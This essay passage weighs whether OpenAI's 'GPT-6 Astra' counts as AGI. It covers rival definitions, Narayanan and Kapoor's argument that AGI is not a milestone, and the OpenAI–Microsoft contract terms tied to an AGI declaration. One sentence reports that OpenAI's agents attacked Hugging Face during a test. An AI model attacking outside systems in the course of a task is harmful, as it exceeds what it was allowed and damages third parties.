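Forrester, a research firm, accepts that AGI exists in an early form and accuses the critics of moving the goalposts. It complains that Marcus helped to write one definition of AGI but then argued from ten requirements set out in a bet, several of which look more like requirements for superintelligence. Forrester bases its case on Astra's ability to learn, collaborate and build tools. According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, Forrester's analysts concede that the learning lasts only for one session and that the collaboration is unreliable. The limit on learning is serious because much intellectual work depends on getting better at a job over months.

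The AGI Society, also cited by Diario TI, found the published evidence insufficient. It could find no comparable tests of Astra for some abilities, so it is unknown whether the model has them. Astra's results on other measurements were less impressive than its results on the puzzles. The Next Web reports that Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' general index at launch, the same as the model it replaced, and did worse than that model at banking support and reasoning over long texts.

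### A milestone or a matter of degree

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, predicted that people would not know when somebody had built AGI. In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI Snake Oil in May 2025, they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which exploded unmistakably and affected the war immediately. They expect AGI's arrival to be open to doubt because they think no particular level of ability has special significance, and they expect its effects to take longer because businesses take decades to adopt a new technology.

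They find a fault in each of the three usual kinds of AGI definition. A definition by effects, such as OpenAI's, depends on the world as much as on the machine. For example, society should not let an AI run large medical experiments on people, so an AI could not do a medical researcher's whole job, no matter how capable it was. A definition by inner workings, such as real understanding, requires observations that nobody knows how to make. A definition by test scores encourages companies to build systems that pass the tests without being useful.

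Narayanan and Kapoor also imagine a much more competent version of OpenAI's o3. It would be superhuman at chess because it could download and run a chess program. It would meet some definitions of AGI, yet probably fail at many real jobs. They conclude that people can meaningfully identify AGI only in retrospect. Brockman's remarks partly support this. Live Science quotes him as expecting that in a couple of years people will look back and date AGI to about this time. Diario TI reports that he admitted the moment of general agreement OpenAI had once imagined never came.

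Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weaker on immediate effects. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so AI can have some consequences before businesses adopt it. But Narayanan and Kapoor want early warning systems for AI that rapidly improves itself. They deny only that the label "AGI" would provide such a warning, since a system could be AGI while far from improving itself, or close to improving itself without being AGI.

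A fixed definition at least prevents people from changing the standard after they see the result. The scheme by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, which scored GPT-5 at 57%, gives equal weight to each of its ten domains. A system with full marks in nine domains and none in storing long-term memories would score 90%, although it would be like an employee with amnesia. A system with 80% in every domain would score lower but might be far more useful. Which one is closer to AGI depends on how hard the missing abilities are to add, which the total score doesn't measure.

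Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* grades systems separately on how broad their abilities are and how well they perform, rather than giving one overall score. This makes the dispute over Astra more precise, because people can disagree about its grade without having to decide whether it is AGI. Builders cannot use the grades to predict when a system will reach the next one.

### What the contract attached to the label

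OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once tied the companies' revenue share to the expert panel's verdict on whether AGI had been reached. Under the October 2025 terms, as OpenAI announced them, a confirmed declaration of AGI would also end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise run until 2030. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI. These terms gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the declaration. The announcement did not explain what test the panel would use.

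Willison records that in February 2026 the companies said the definition and the process were unchanged. Two months later, an amendment made the payments independent of technological progress. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI would keep paying until 2030, up to a cap, and that Microsoft's licence would no longer be exclusive. Neither this announcement nor the matching text in OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* mentions AGI or the panel. Directions on Microsoft (2026) interprets the new terms as removing the AGI condition.

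The announcements do not include the whole contract, so the panel could still have a role in the rights to research methods. But the revenue share clearly no longer depends on the panel, so when Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era in September, his claim did not change what OpenAI owed Microsoft.

### Seeing abilities without agreeing on the name

Builders can disagree about whether something is AGI and still see it coming. Suppose two engineers both expect that by next spring their company's agents will complete software projects that take a person a month, but will forget each project when it ends. Even if only one of them calls that AGI, they could agree on every precaution. A company can therefore tie its promises to particular abilities, as OpenAI did with hacking, without using the term "AGI".

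The meaning of "AGI" matters when a promise depends on it, as in OpenAI's charter, and when different definitions would be met at very different times. In the December 2024 survey of researchers, the forecast dates for machines doing every task and for machines doing every occupation were 56 years apart. If two builders read the evidence equally well but used these different definitions, one could announce that AGI was two years away while the other still expected to wait decades.

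Because people disagree about what AGI means, they also can't agree on whether the builders' own warnings were accurate. In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI as the company had traditionally understood it. He gave twenty months' notice if Astra is AGI, but raised a false alarm, as Herbert Simon did, if AGI takes another thirty years.
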